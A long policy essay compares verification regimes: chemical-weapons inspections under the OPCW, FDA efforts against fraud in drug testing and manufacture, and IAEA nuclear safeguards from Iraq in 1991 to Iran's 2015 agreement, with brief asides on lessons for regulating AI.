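The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It has 193 members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. For inspections, it sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them.

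| Chemicals | Examples | Yearly amount a plant must declare | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Over 100 g, for research or medicine | Regular; a country may hold one tonne at most |
| Schedule 2: limited industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Over 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours' notice, up to 96 hours on site |
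| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Over 30 tonnes | 120 hours' notice, up to 24 hours on site |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | As for Schedule 3 |

Each member sets up a national authority, which collects reports from companies and sends a declaration to the OPCW every year. The OPCW then picks plants to inspect. At a typical plant, inspectors hear a briefing, tour the equipment and compare production records with the declaration. They may also take samples. They mainly check whether the plant is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

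Annual limits keep the burden on industry low. For Schedule 3 plants and plants making other organic chemicals, a country must accept at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. With 400 sites, the formula gives 23, so the limit of 20 applies. If the OPCW chose sites at random, each would have a 5% chance of being inspected in a given year. By the earlier deterrence calculation, even if inspectors never missed a violation, they would deter a site from cheating only if it expected to lose more than 19 times as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating.

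A member that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The accused country cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs a majority in favour.

The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at an airport or other entry point. It may then dispute the boundary of the site, but it must let the team inside within 108 hours of arrival. With the minimum notice, the country has up to five days to prepare, which would be long enough to move some munitions. To make this harder, the rules require the country to start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival, and they allow inspectors to check the exits themselves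 later. Chemical residues may also survive a hasty clean-up.

Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, meaning they inspect within agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The host may shroud equipment, remove confidential papers and switch off computer screens. It can ask inspectors to test samples only for listed chemicals, or to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

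### Industry's part in the chemical treaty

Chemical companies had reasons to support a ban on chemical weapons. During the 1980s Iraq made chemical weapons with equipment and ingredients from Western suppliers, and a West German company helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Executives wanted to distance their industry from this trade. They also expected governments to write a treaty with or without their advice, and preferred rules that factories could follow. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives publicly backed a ban. Their associations advised negotiators on reporting thresholds and the protection of trade secrets.

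From the late 1980s, governments ran dozens of trial inspections, first at civilian plants and later at military sites. Inspectors could generally check a plant against its declaration in a few days, but production records and samples could expose trade secrets unless both sides agreed in advance how to handle them. British trials at sensitive military sites showed that hosts could cover secret equipment and still let inspectors look for chemical weapons. The United States had proposed far more sweeping access in 1984, but in 1991 it accepted limits on challenge inspections. Because most hosts cooperated, the trials tested whether secrets could be protected better than they tested whether inspectors could detect cheating.

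The treaty also gave countries a financial reason to join, because members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members in 2000. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty so that they would not lose exports. Their support made it hard for opponents of inspection to claim that they were protecting the industry. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

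### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden weapons

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified that the agents were destroyed. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. Few arms treaties have eliminated so much of a weapon under international supervision, but the total excludes any stocks that governments did not declare.

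Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under international pressure after a nerve-agent attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors supervised their removal the following year. OPCW staff kept finding gaps in the declaration, and chemical attacks continued. At first the OPCW could establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A joint team with the United Nations named those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible, and it set up a team to do so.

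In April 2020 the team blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. According to *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), an article on al-bab, a website about the Arab world, Syria must have either kept undeclared sarin or made more. OPCW members had known for years that Syria's declaration was unreliable when they suspended its voting rights in 2021, a small penalty for a government fighting for survival.

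Inspectors could begin a full search only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities invited them in. In January 2026, 12 years after the old government declared its stockpile, the OPCW (2026) visited a military base holding undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported in May that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* said that Syria had destroyed 42 munitions and regained its rights by October.

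In the same statement, Britain also accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both accusations. The OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile in September 2017, about five months before the attack in England. At the time of that attack, members had not yet added Novichok agents to the treaty's schedules, although its general ban already covered them.

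Despite these cases, no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined the option after an attack in Douma killed about 43 people, and called it "uncharted territory". In July 2025 the OPCW was still updating its members on its readiness to carry one out. A request would amount to a public accusation and might expose an intelligence source. If inspectors then found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and the accused innocent. In Syria, governments could instead use investigations of alleged attacks, which started from victims and samples, whereas challenge inspections were meant to catch hidden weapons before anyone used them.

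### Where military and civilian uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe trace such differences to the technology. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. If the technology is used throughout the economy or much of the military, that access exposes more unrelated secrets. Their account helps predict where Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detection and espionage will be worst. Missile silos are easy to recognise and largely separate from civilian life, whereas a fermenter in an ordinary factory can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres, which are easy to see but serve many users, between these extremes.

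Only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, and integration into the economy alone cannot explain this, because chemistry is at least as widespread as biotechnology. The industries differ more in how easily outsiders can recognise a weapon. Sarin has a fixed chemical structure and almost no civilian use, so an instrument can test for it without revealing what else a plant makes. The anthrax in a weapon may be the same strain that a laboratory uses to test vaccines, and staff can remove evidence by sterilising a fermenter in hours.

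Chlorine is not on any of the chemical treaty's schedules because countries use it in enormous quantities, for instance to treat water. Investigators concluded that Syrian forces dropped it on towns, including Douma, after the government had given up its declared stockpile. No routine inspection could have removed Syria's chlorine, as Vaynman and Volpe's account would suggest. Their account is less help in explaining the case of Syria's hidden sarin, which any inspector could have identified once they found it.

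The politics of the two treaties also differed. Chemical companies helped to design inspections while American drug companies resisted them, and by 1991 the United States had decided to destroy its chemical weapons whatever happened in the talks. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered. But managed access addresses only one of the problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because it can protect a vaccine maker's secrets without making a vaccine plant any easier to tell apart from a weapons plant.

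## Fraud in drug testing and manufacture, 1976 to 2026

A drug company runs and pays for the tests used to decide whether it may sell its product. The regulator receives a report of those tests, much as the IAEA receives a state's accounts of its nuclear material. Until the mid-1970s, officials mostly accepted such reports without question, according to *Development in the 1970s*, a history by RQA, an association of quality-assurance specialists.

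### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested chemicals and drugs on animals for other companies. It ran about 22,000 studies, or 35–40% of all tests in private American laboratories, according to *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023). In 1976 FDA inspectors discovered that IBT's reports did not match its raw data. Monsanto, a chemical company and IBT client, described the discovery in *Testing fraud* (2005).

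IBT staff had replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. A laboratory assistant later testified that Paul Wright, the toxicologist in charge, made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto and returned to Monsanto in 1972. In 1975 IBT sent Monsanto a draft report that described one of its chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT made the change. Rosner and Markowitz have testified as experts against Monsanto, but their account relies on company documents and sworn testimony. In 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted Wright and two other former IBT officials of fraud.

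Auditors later found 618 of 867 IBT studies invalid, according to OnePointe Solutions, a laboratory supplier. IBT had escaped detection for years because nobody was comparing its reports with their raw data. If the audited studies were typical, an inspector who did this for two randomly chosen reports would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one invalid study.

The FDA issued rules on good laboratory practice in December 1978. Before each study, a laboratory must write a plan and name one scientist responsible for the study. It must also keep the raw data and tissue specimens. A quality-assurance unit, separate from the people doing the study, checks their work. Inspectors can trace a figure in the final report back to the original measurement, and the FDA can reject the study or disqualify the laboratory. Smaller laboratories had complained that the cost would be prohibitive, according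 to passages of the rule quoted by POGO, an American watchdog group.

ENSSER, a European network of scientists, objects that companies still choose and pay the laboratories, and that good laboratory practice doesn't guarantee good science. A laboratory can indeed keep perfect records of a badly designed study, but the records at least let a regulator draw its own conclusion from the data rather than rely on the client's wording. The FDA makes similar checks on human trials by sending investigators to clinics to compare the results a company submitted with the patients' medical records.

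### Bribes and substituted samples

Since 1984 a company has been able to get approval for a generic drug, a copy of an existing medicine, without repeating the original clinical trials. It mainly has to show that its copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood at about the same rate. The first copy on the market usually earns the most, so companies had a strong reason to seek approval before their rivals.

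Mylan, a generic drug manufacturer, suspected that FDA staff were favouring its competitors and hired private detectives, who found evidence in a reviewer's household rubbish. Mylan took the evidence to a congressional committee. By 1989 investigators had established that several FDA employees had accepted money or gifts from companies whose applications they handled. The inquiry also exposed false tests. Vitarine, for example, had submitted the brand-name drug Dyazide for testing in place of its own copy, so the test found a match because it compared Dyazide with itself.

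A laboratory could accurately measure the wrong capsules, so good laboratory records would not have revealed this fraud. The FDA therefore began requiring laboratories to keep samples of both drugs for at least five years, with enough of each for the agency to repeat its quality tests five times. The laboratory picks these samples at random from what the company sends and stores them itself, so the company cannot swap them afterwards. The FDA can then compare the tested capsules with those the factory sells.

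In 1991 the FDA also adopted a policy of suspending its review of a company's applications if it found a pattern of false data. The company has to show that its remaining data are reliable before the review resumes. In 1992 Congress added debarment, under which the FDA must bar a company convicted of a felony connected with a generic application from submitting new ones for at least a year. The FDA must also permanently bar convicted individuals from working for drug applicants. Because debarment also puts a company's future products at risk, even a modest chance of detection can deter fraud.

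### User fees and capture

Bribery is the crudest form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. Critics more often attribute capture to the fees that companies have paid since 1992 for the review of new drugs. Fees for generic drugs began only in 2012, so they cannot explain the bribes that generic drug companies paid in the 1980s.

Every five years, the FDA negotiates the terms of the fee programme, including its own deadlines, with the companies whose fees pay for much of its reviewing work. In August 2026 it published its proposed commitments for 2028–2032, which include new meetings with companies about problems at their factories, according to Mondaq's *Root Causes* (2026).

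Deadlines may affect drug safety. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to later have serious safety problems. FDA officials disputed the result using the agency's own records. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of the agency's 11 outside advisers had accepted the company's main trial as sufficient evidence that the drug worked. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely agency staff had worked with the manufacturer.

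However, a company owes the fee when it applies, and the FDA keeps the money even if it refuses the drug. The fees also pay for reviewers, a shortage of whom had delayed useful medicines. The evidence that fees influence the speed and procedures of review is therefore stronger than the evidence that they buy individual approvals. The AI Now Institute nevertheless lists industry capture among the main practical problems for any similar regulation of AI.

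### Vioxx and duties after approval

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The next year, in a trial of about 8,000 patients, 20 people taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The published article included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks, although Merck had reported the other three to the FDA.

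The FDA could not order Merck to change the label on Vioxx, and the two sides took until April 2002 to agree on a warning. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a longer trial recorded 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on the drug, compared with 0.78 on a placebo. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

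Even an honest approval trial could easily have missed this risk. If 1,000 patients took the drug for six months and another 1,000 took a placebo, doctors would expect, at those rates, seven or eight events in the drug group and four in the placebo group. Chance could easily produce that difference. But once millions of people take the drug, the same difference means tens of thousands of extra cases.

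In 2007 Congress let the FDA order safety studies and label changes after approval, and fine companies that refuse. Congress also told the agency to build a system for detecting side effects in insurance and medical records, so it would depend less on companies' reports.

### Trials missing from the journals

Doctors get much of what they know about a drug from journals, which had been publishing a favorable selection of trial results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published versions.

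| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as a success | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 48 apparent successes in 51 trials, or 94%, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The published articles also made the drugs' average benefit look 32% larger than it was in the full data. Turner and colleagues could not tell how far companies, researchers or journal editors were responsible for these discrepancies.

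In each of the 11 disguised trials, the drug had failed on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, and the article highlighted a different one. If researchers measure 20 independent outcomes at the one-sided 2.5% level, a useless drug has a 40% chance of succeeding on at least one.

The FDA was harder to mislead because companies had to register their trials with it and specify their methods beforehand. They then had to submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalysed. Public registration gives outsiders part of the same protection. Researchers record the trial and its main outcome in an open database before enrolling patients, so anyone can later notice if the trial has no results or if an article reports a different main outcome from the one registered.

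Leading medical journals made trial registration a condition of publication in 2005, and a 2007 law requires companies and researchers to post the results of many trials in a public database, normally within a year of completion. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Seven of the 15 negative trials were published with their results fairly described, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. This improvement is what one would expect if registration worked, although the sample is small and other changes may have contributed.

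Many researchers still ignore the duty to post trial results. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the database, and that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, but RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* found no record of any such fines in the previous five years. Anyone can easily find missing results by searching the database, so the weak point is enforcement.

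### Ranbaxy and its whistleblower

Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug companies, sold generic medicines in the United States and many other countries. In 2004 a manager, Dinesh Thakur, reviewed its applications on his superior's orders and found that the company had invented much of the supporting data. He resigned in 2005 and wrote to the FDA.

In 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs. In May 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted selling substandard drugs from two Indian plants and making false statements to the FDA (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*).

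Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, which show how fast a medicine breaks down. A company is supposed to test stored samples every few months. Ranbaxy tested some on the same day or within a few days of each other, but reported dates months apart. It also kept selling an acne drug for 13 months after the drug failed a stability test, according to *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, a law firm's summary of the case.

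An audit trail can expose this kind of fraud. Laboratory instruments and computers automatically log who entered, changed or deleted each result, and when. An inspector can compare the log with the dates in the report, or look for failed tests that staff deleted before repeating them. But the log only helps if somebody examines it, and a laboratory can still hide tests by running them on a machine it doesn't show to inspectors.

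Thakur knew where to look for evidence of fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. In this case, the fraud was that public health programmes had paid for substandard drugs. Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle the civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur received about $48.6 million, roughly a fifth of the federal government's share of the civil settlement.

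A reward of that size can compensate an employee for a ruined career, and it makes every employee who knows about fraud a possible witness. Enforcement was still slow, with nearly eight years between Thakur's letter and the guilty plea. Prosecutors charged no Ranbaxy executives, although American law lets them convict a responsible manager of a minor offence without proving that the manager knew about the violation.

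### Inspecting factories abroad

The FDA could punish Ranbaxy because the company wanted to sell in the United States. The agency has no authority to enter a factory in India, but it can stop the factory's products at the American border. It can do this solely because the owner delays or refuses an inspection. Foreign companies therefore accept American inspectors so that they can sell to Americans, and no treaty or world inspectorate is needed.

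In December 2025, Sun Pharmaceutical confirmed that its plant at Halol in Gujarat had received the worst of the FDA's three inspection grades. An import alert, an order to detain a factory's goods at the border, was still blocking most of the plant's shipments to the United States, according to Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026). The FDA sometimes exempts drugs from an import alert to avoid a shortage. India supplies about 40% of the generic medicines sold in the United States, so a complete ban on a large supplier could harm American patients.

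About 58% of the factories registered to make drugs for the American market are overseas. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the number of inspections in each fiscal year. The last column shows the number of sites divided by the number of inspections in 2023.

| Location | Sites, January 2024 | Inspections, 2019 | Inspections, 2021 | Inspections, 2023 | Years to visit every site once |
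|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 592 | 305 | 9 | 212 | 2.8 |
| China | 487 | 167 | 25 | 90 | 5.4 |
| Other foreign countries | 1,684 | 505 | 25 | 319 | 5.3 |
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 306 | 444 | 4.5 |

The pandemic explains the collapse in inspections in 2021, but a shortage of staff slowed the recovery. Between October 2021 and June 2024 the FDA hired 105 investigators and lost the same number from its main pool of about 230 posts. In June 2024 seven of its nine investigator posts in China were vacant, as were four of seven in India. The FDA ranks sites by risk instead of visiting them in rotation, so some factories wait much longer than the average.

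Foreign factories also received up to 12 weeks' notice of inspections, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Most American factories got no warning, and the OPCW gives a chemical plant two to five days. The FDA says it still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States. Twelve weeks is enough time to clean a factory and rewrite its records, so the true difference may have been larger.

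The FDA began a trial of unannounced inspections in India and China in 2022, and in May 2025 it said it would expand them to other countries. It also planned to clarify that inspectors should refuse transport and lodging from the companies they inspect. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that the FDA's India office raised its share of unannounced inspections from 47% in fiscal year 2025 to 87% in the first part of fiscal year 2026, and that the China office raised its share from 19% to 61%.

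In India, about 65 of 139 inspections were surprise visits in the first period, and 66 of 76 were in the second. In China, the number of surprise visits rose from about 36 to 70. These visits take more staff because the FDA sends two investigators, for safety, instead of the usual one. Sidley's *US FDA Plans to Increase the Number of Surprise Foreign Inspections* (2025) warned that vacancies and that year's staff cuts could limit the expansion. In April 2026, the agency began one-day visits to lower-risk sites, partly to cover more of them.

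In calendar year 2025, the number of Indian drug factories with the worst grade fell from 20 to 11, according to Rediff. Inspections also fell, from 284 to 212, so the failure rate declined only from 7.0% to 5.2%. With such small numbers, that decline could be chance, and it is weak evidence about whether the factories improved.

Clinical trials have also moved abroad. After three deaths in gene-therapy trials in China, two members of Congress asked the FDA to reject Chinese trial data unless it had recently audited the trial site. In September 2026 FDA officials promised more foreign inspections but did not adopt that rule, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. The FDA can already reject foreign data when it cannot validate them, which may require inspecting the site.

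### Relying on other countries' inspectors

Regulators can make fewer visits by using each other's reports, provided they apply similar standards. In 1981 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept safety studies from one another's laboratories that followed good laboratory practice. From 1990 American, European and Japanese regulators worked with drug companies on common rules for trials and a common format for applications.

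A 2012 law let the FDA recognise inspections by foreign regulators that it judges capable of meeting American requirements. It now has agreements with European regulators that let it use their reports instead of sending its own staff. FDA inspections in Germany fell from 69 in 2019 to 20 in 2023. Since 2020 the FDA has also recognised some European inspections of factories in other regions, including India and China. During the trial of unannounced visits in India, FDA inspectors twice found another country's regulator already at the factory.

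Mutual recognition of drug inspections depends on a common interest that nuclear rivals lack. German officials want German patients to have safe drugs, so they have their own reasons to carry out proper inspections, which the FDA then relies on. A government that mainly wants to protect an export industry has weaker reasons to inspect properly. The FDA has no mutual recognition agreement with India or China, where nearly 40% of the foreign factories are.

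Control over market access also protects only countries that have inspectors and a market that manufacturers want to keep. Dozens of children died in Gambia and Uzbekistan in 2022 and 2023 after taking cough syrups made in India, according to News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*. The World Health Organization found that the syrups contained diethylene glycol, the same poison that Massengill used in its elixir in 1937.

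## Undeclared nuclear programmes, from Iraq in 1991 to Iran in 2026

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. About twice a year, inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check its reactors and the highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied as fuel. They always found the fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site, which inspectors had no routine right to enter.

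In 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha before it started up, fearing that Iraq would use its plutonium for weapons. Iraq then worked in secret on enriching uranium, mainly with calutrons, which use magnets to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped the method as too expensive, so few outsiders were looking for it.

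### What inspectors found in Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare and give up any nuclear weapons programme, and to let IAEA inspectors go wherever they needed to. Iraq at first said it had no such programme. In June inspectors photographed trucks leaving a military base near Fallujah with large pieces of calutrons, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. In September another team found documents on bomb design, and Iraqi officials held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to give the documents back.

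Iraq had made only a few grams of highly enriched uranium. Its main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, had a design capacity of about 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, but few of the machines were running when the war began. Experts' estimates of how much longer Iraq needed to build a bomb ranged from about a year to several years. The IAEA later judged that Iraq had been close to mastering both enrichment and the explosive part of a bomb.

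After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract the uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and build one bomb by April 1991. Inspectors checked the fuel in November and found it all there. At the usual interval they would have returned in about May, a month after Iraq's target date. Iraq's schedule was probably unrealistic, and allied bombing in January 1991 ended the work. Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. More frequent visits could have caught this diversion in time, but they would not have revealed the calutrons.

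### North Korea's samples and South Africa's records

North Korea's inspection agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, all in 1990. To test this claim, inspectors wiped equipment at its Yongbyon nuclear centre with cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories.

The test used radioactive decay to date when plutonium had been separated. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so it builds up from zero after each separation. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. The samples from North Korea gave several different dates, so the country had separated plutonium more than once. The samples could not show how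 much plutonium it had made.

In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste stores in North Korea, which American satellites had photographed. It already had the power to use such inspections to visit places outside a state's declaration. North Korea said the sites were military and refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider leaving but imposed no sanctions.

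In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium work under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 13 years after laboratories had exposed its false declaration. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 but have been out of the country since 2009. The European Union still called for their return in the EEAS's *EU Statement* to the UN General Assembly.

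South Africa built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991 without at first mentioning them. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs in March 1993, and his government let inspectors visit any site and read years of operating records from its enrichment plant. The inspectors used the records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant should have made, and the result matched the remaining stock within the limits of measurement. South Africa could have forged some records, but a convincing forgery would have had to match thousands of daily entries, the waste and the accounts of former staff. Even with this cooperation, the IAEA needed about two years to reach its conclusion.

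### The Additional Protocol of 1997

After the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA's Board confirmed that inspectors could request special inspections at undeclared sites and use information from intelligence services. But the confrontation with North Korea showed that such a request could amount to a public accusation. In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that makes wider access more routine. The protocol aims to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Additional Protocol*, 2021).

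A state that accepts the Additional Protocol has to describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also report research on making nuclear fuel, even if the work uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. A secret programme needs suppliers, engineers and machinery, so each extra category of information gives inspectors another chance to notice a contradiction.

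Under the protocol, inspectors can normally visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a nuclear site they are already inspecting. At Tuwaitha, they could have used the two-hour rule to ask to see the buildings next door. Away from nuclear sites, however, they usually need an unanswered question or an inconsistency to justify a visit, and the state can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets.

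Environmental samples can reveal nuclear work that a building's owner has not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium. A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre wide weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for an instrument to measure its enrichment. Such particles settle in cracks and ventilation ducts and are very hard to remove completely.

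The IAEA also studies commercial satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. Governments send it tips, which it has to check. In March 2003 the United States was using documents about a uranium sale from Niger as evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. IAEA staff showed that the documents were forgeries and reported finding no sign of a revived programme. The United States still invaded Iraq that month, and later searches confirmed that the IAEA was right.

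Analysts combine all this information to judge whether a state's whole nuclear programme makes sense, instead of only checking each plant's accounts. If they find no sign of diversion or undeclared work, the IAEA concludes that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It can then inspect the declared plants less often, which is some reward for the state's greater openness.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary. El Balad's figures for 2025 imply that 138 states had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, one more than in 2024. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, another 47 states had only the safeguards agreement at the end of 2024, and four had neither. The states without the protocol included Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria.

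Brazil opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. It has a political objection to accepting more duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. South Africa wants every state to adopt the measure but agrees that it is voluntary. Refusing it is therefore weak evidence of a secret programme, though a government that had one could give the same reasons as Brazil.

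Some states with little nuclear material have even looser terms, which suspend most inspection duties. In 2005 the IAEA's Board judged the original version of these terms to be a weakness. Fifteen states still used it at the end of 2024, and the IAEA draws no conclusions about them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### Libya, Syria and South Korea

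Libya had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol when it began buying centrifuges in the 1990s from a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. The network also sold it a bomb design. American and British intelligence services penetrated the network, and in October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi, who was already negotiating with both governments, renounced the programme in December. Inspectors then helped to confirm what Libya had bought, but they had not discovered the purchases themselves.

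In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor in Syria. In April 2008 the United States said the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building before it let inspectors visit that June. The inspectors still found uranium particles of a kind that Syria had not declared. Syria refused further visits, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. The IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. The IAEA never requested a special inspection in Syria, just as no government has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

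The authorities that took over after Syria's government fell in December 2024 have been more cooperative. The EEAS welcomed their work with the IAEA to clarify the remaining questions.

Neither country had the protocol in force, so their cases show how the older system failed, and only indirectly what the new one could do. South Korea is a better test. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, and that August it told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. They had also separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982. The wider declarations and the prospect of more intrusive inspections gave the government a strong reason to come forward. But the experiments were tiny, and South Korea was an open country with no apparent plan to build a bomb. The case is therefore encouraging evidence that the protocol can bring accidental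 or unauthorised omissions to light, but much weaker evidence of how it would work against a government determined to hide a programme.

### Iran before the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied that it did not yet have to declare the plant, because its safeguards rules required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992 the IAEA had asked states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it, and Iran accepted this stricter rule in 2003.

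Inspectors soon found older work that Iran should already have declared. Iran had secretly imported uranium from China in 1991 and tested centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. It delayed sampling at the workshop for months and renovated part of it, but inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium there in August 2003. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment, and tests on parts from Pakistan later supported this explanation for most of the particles. The samples had exposed the undeclared centrifuge work, but anyone who took them as proof that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium would probably have been wrong.

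Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it, without ratifying it, until February 2006, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when it refused, imposed sanctions. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it only a few days earlier.

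### What the 2015 agreement added

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned its limits.

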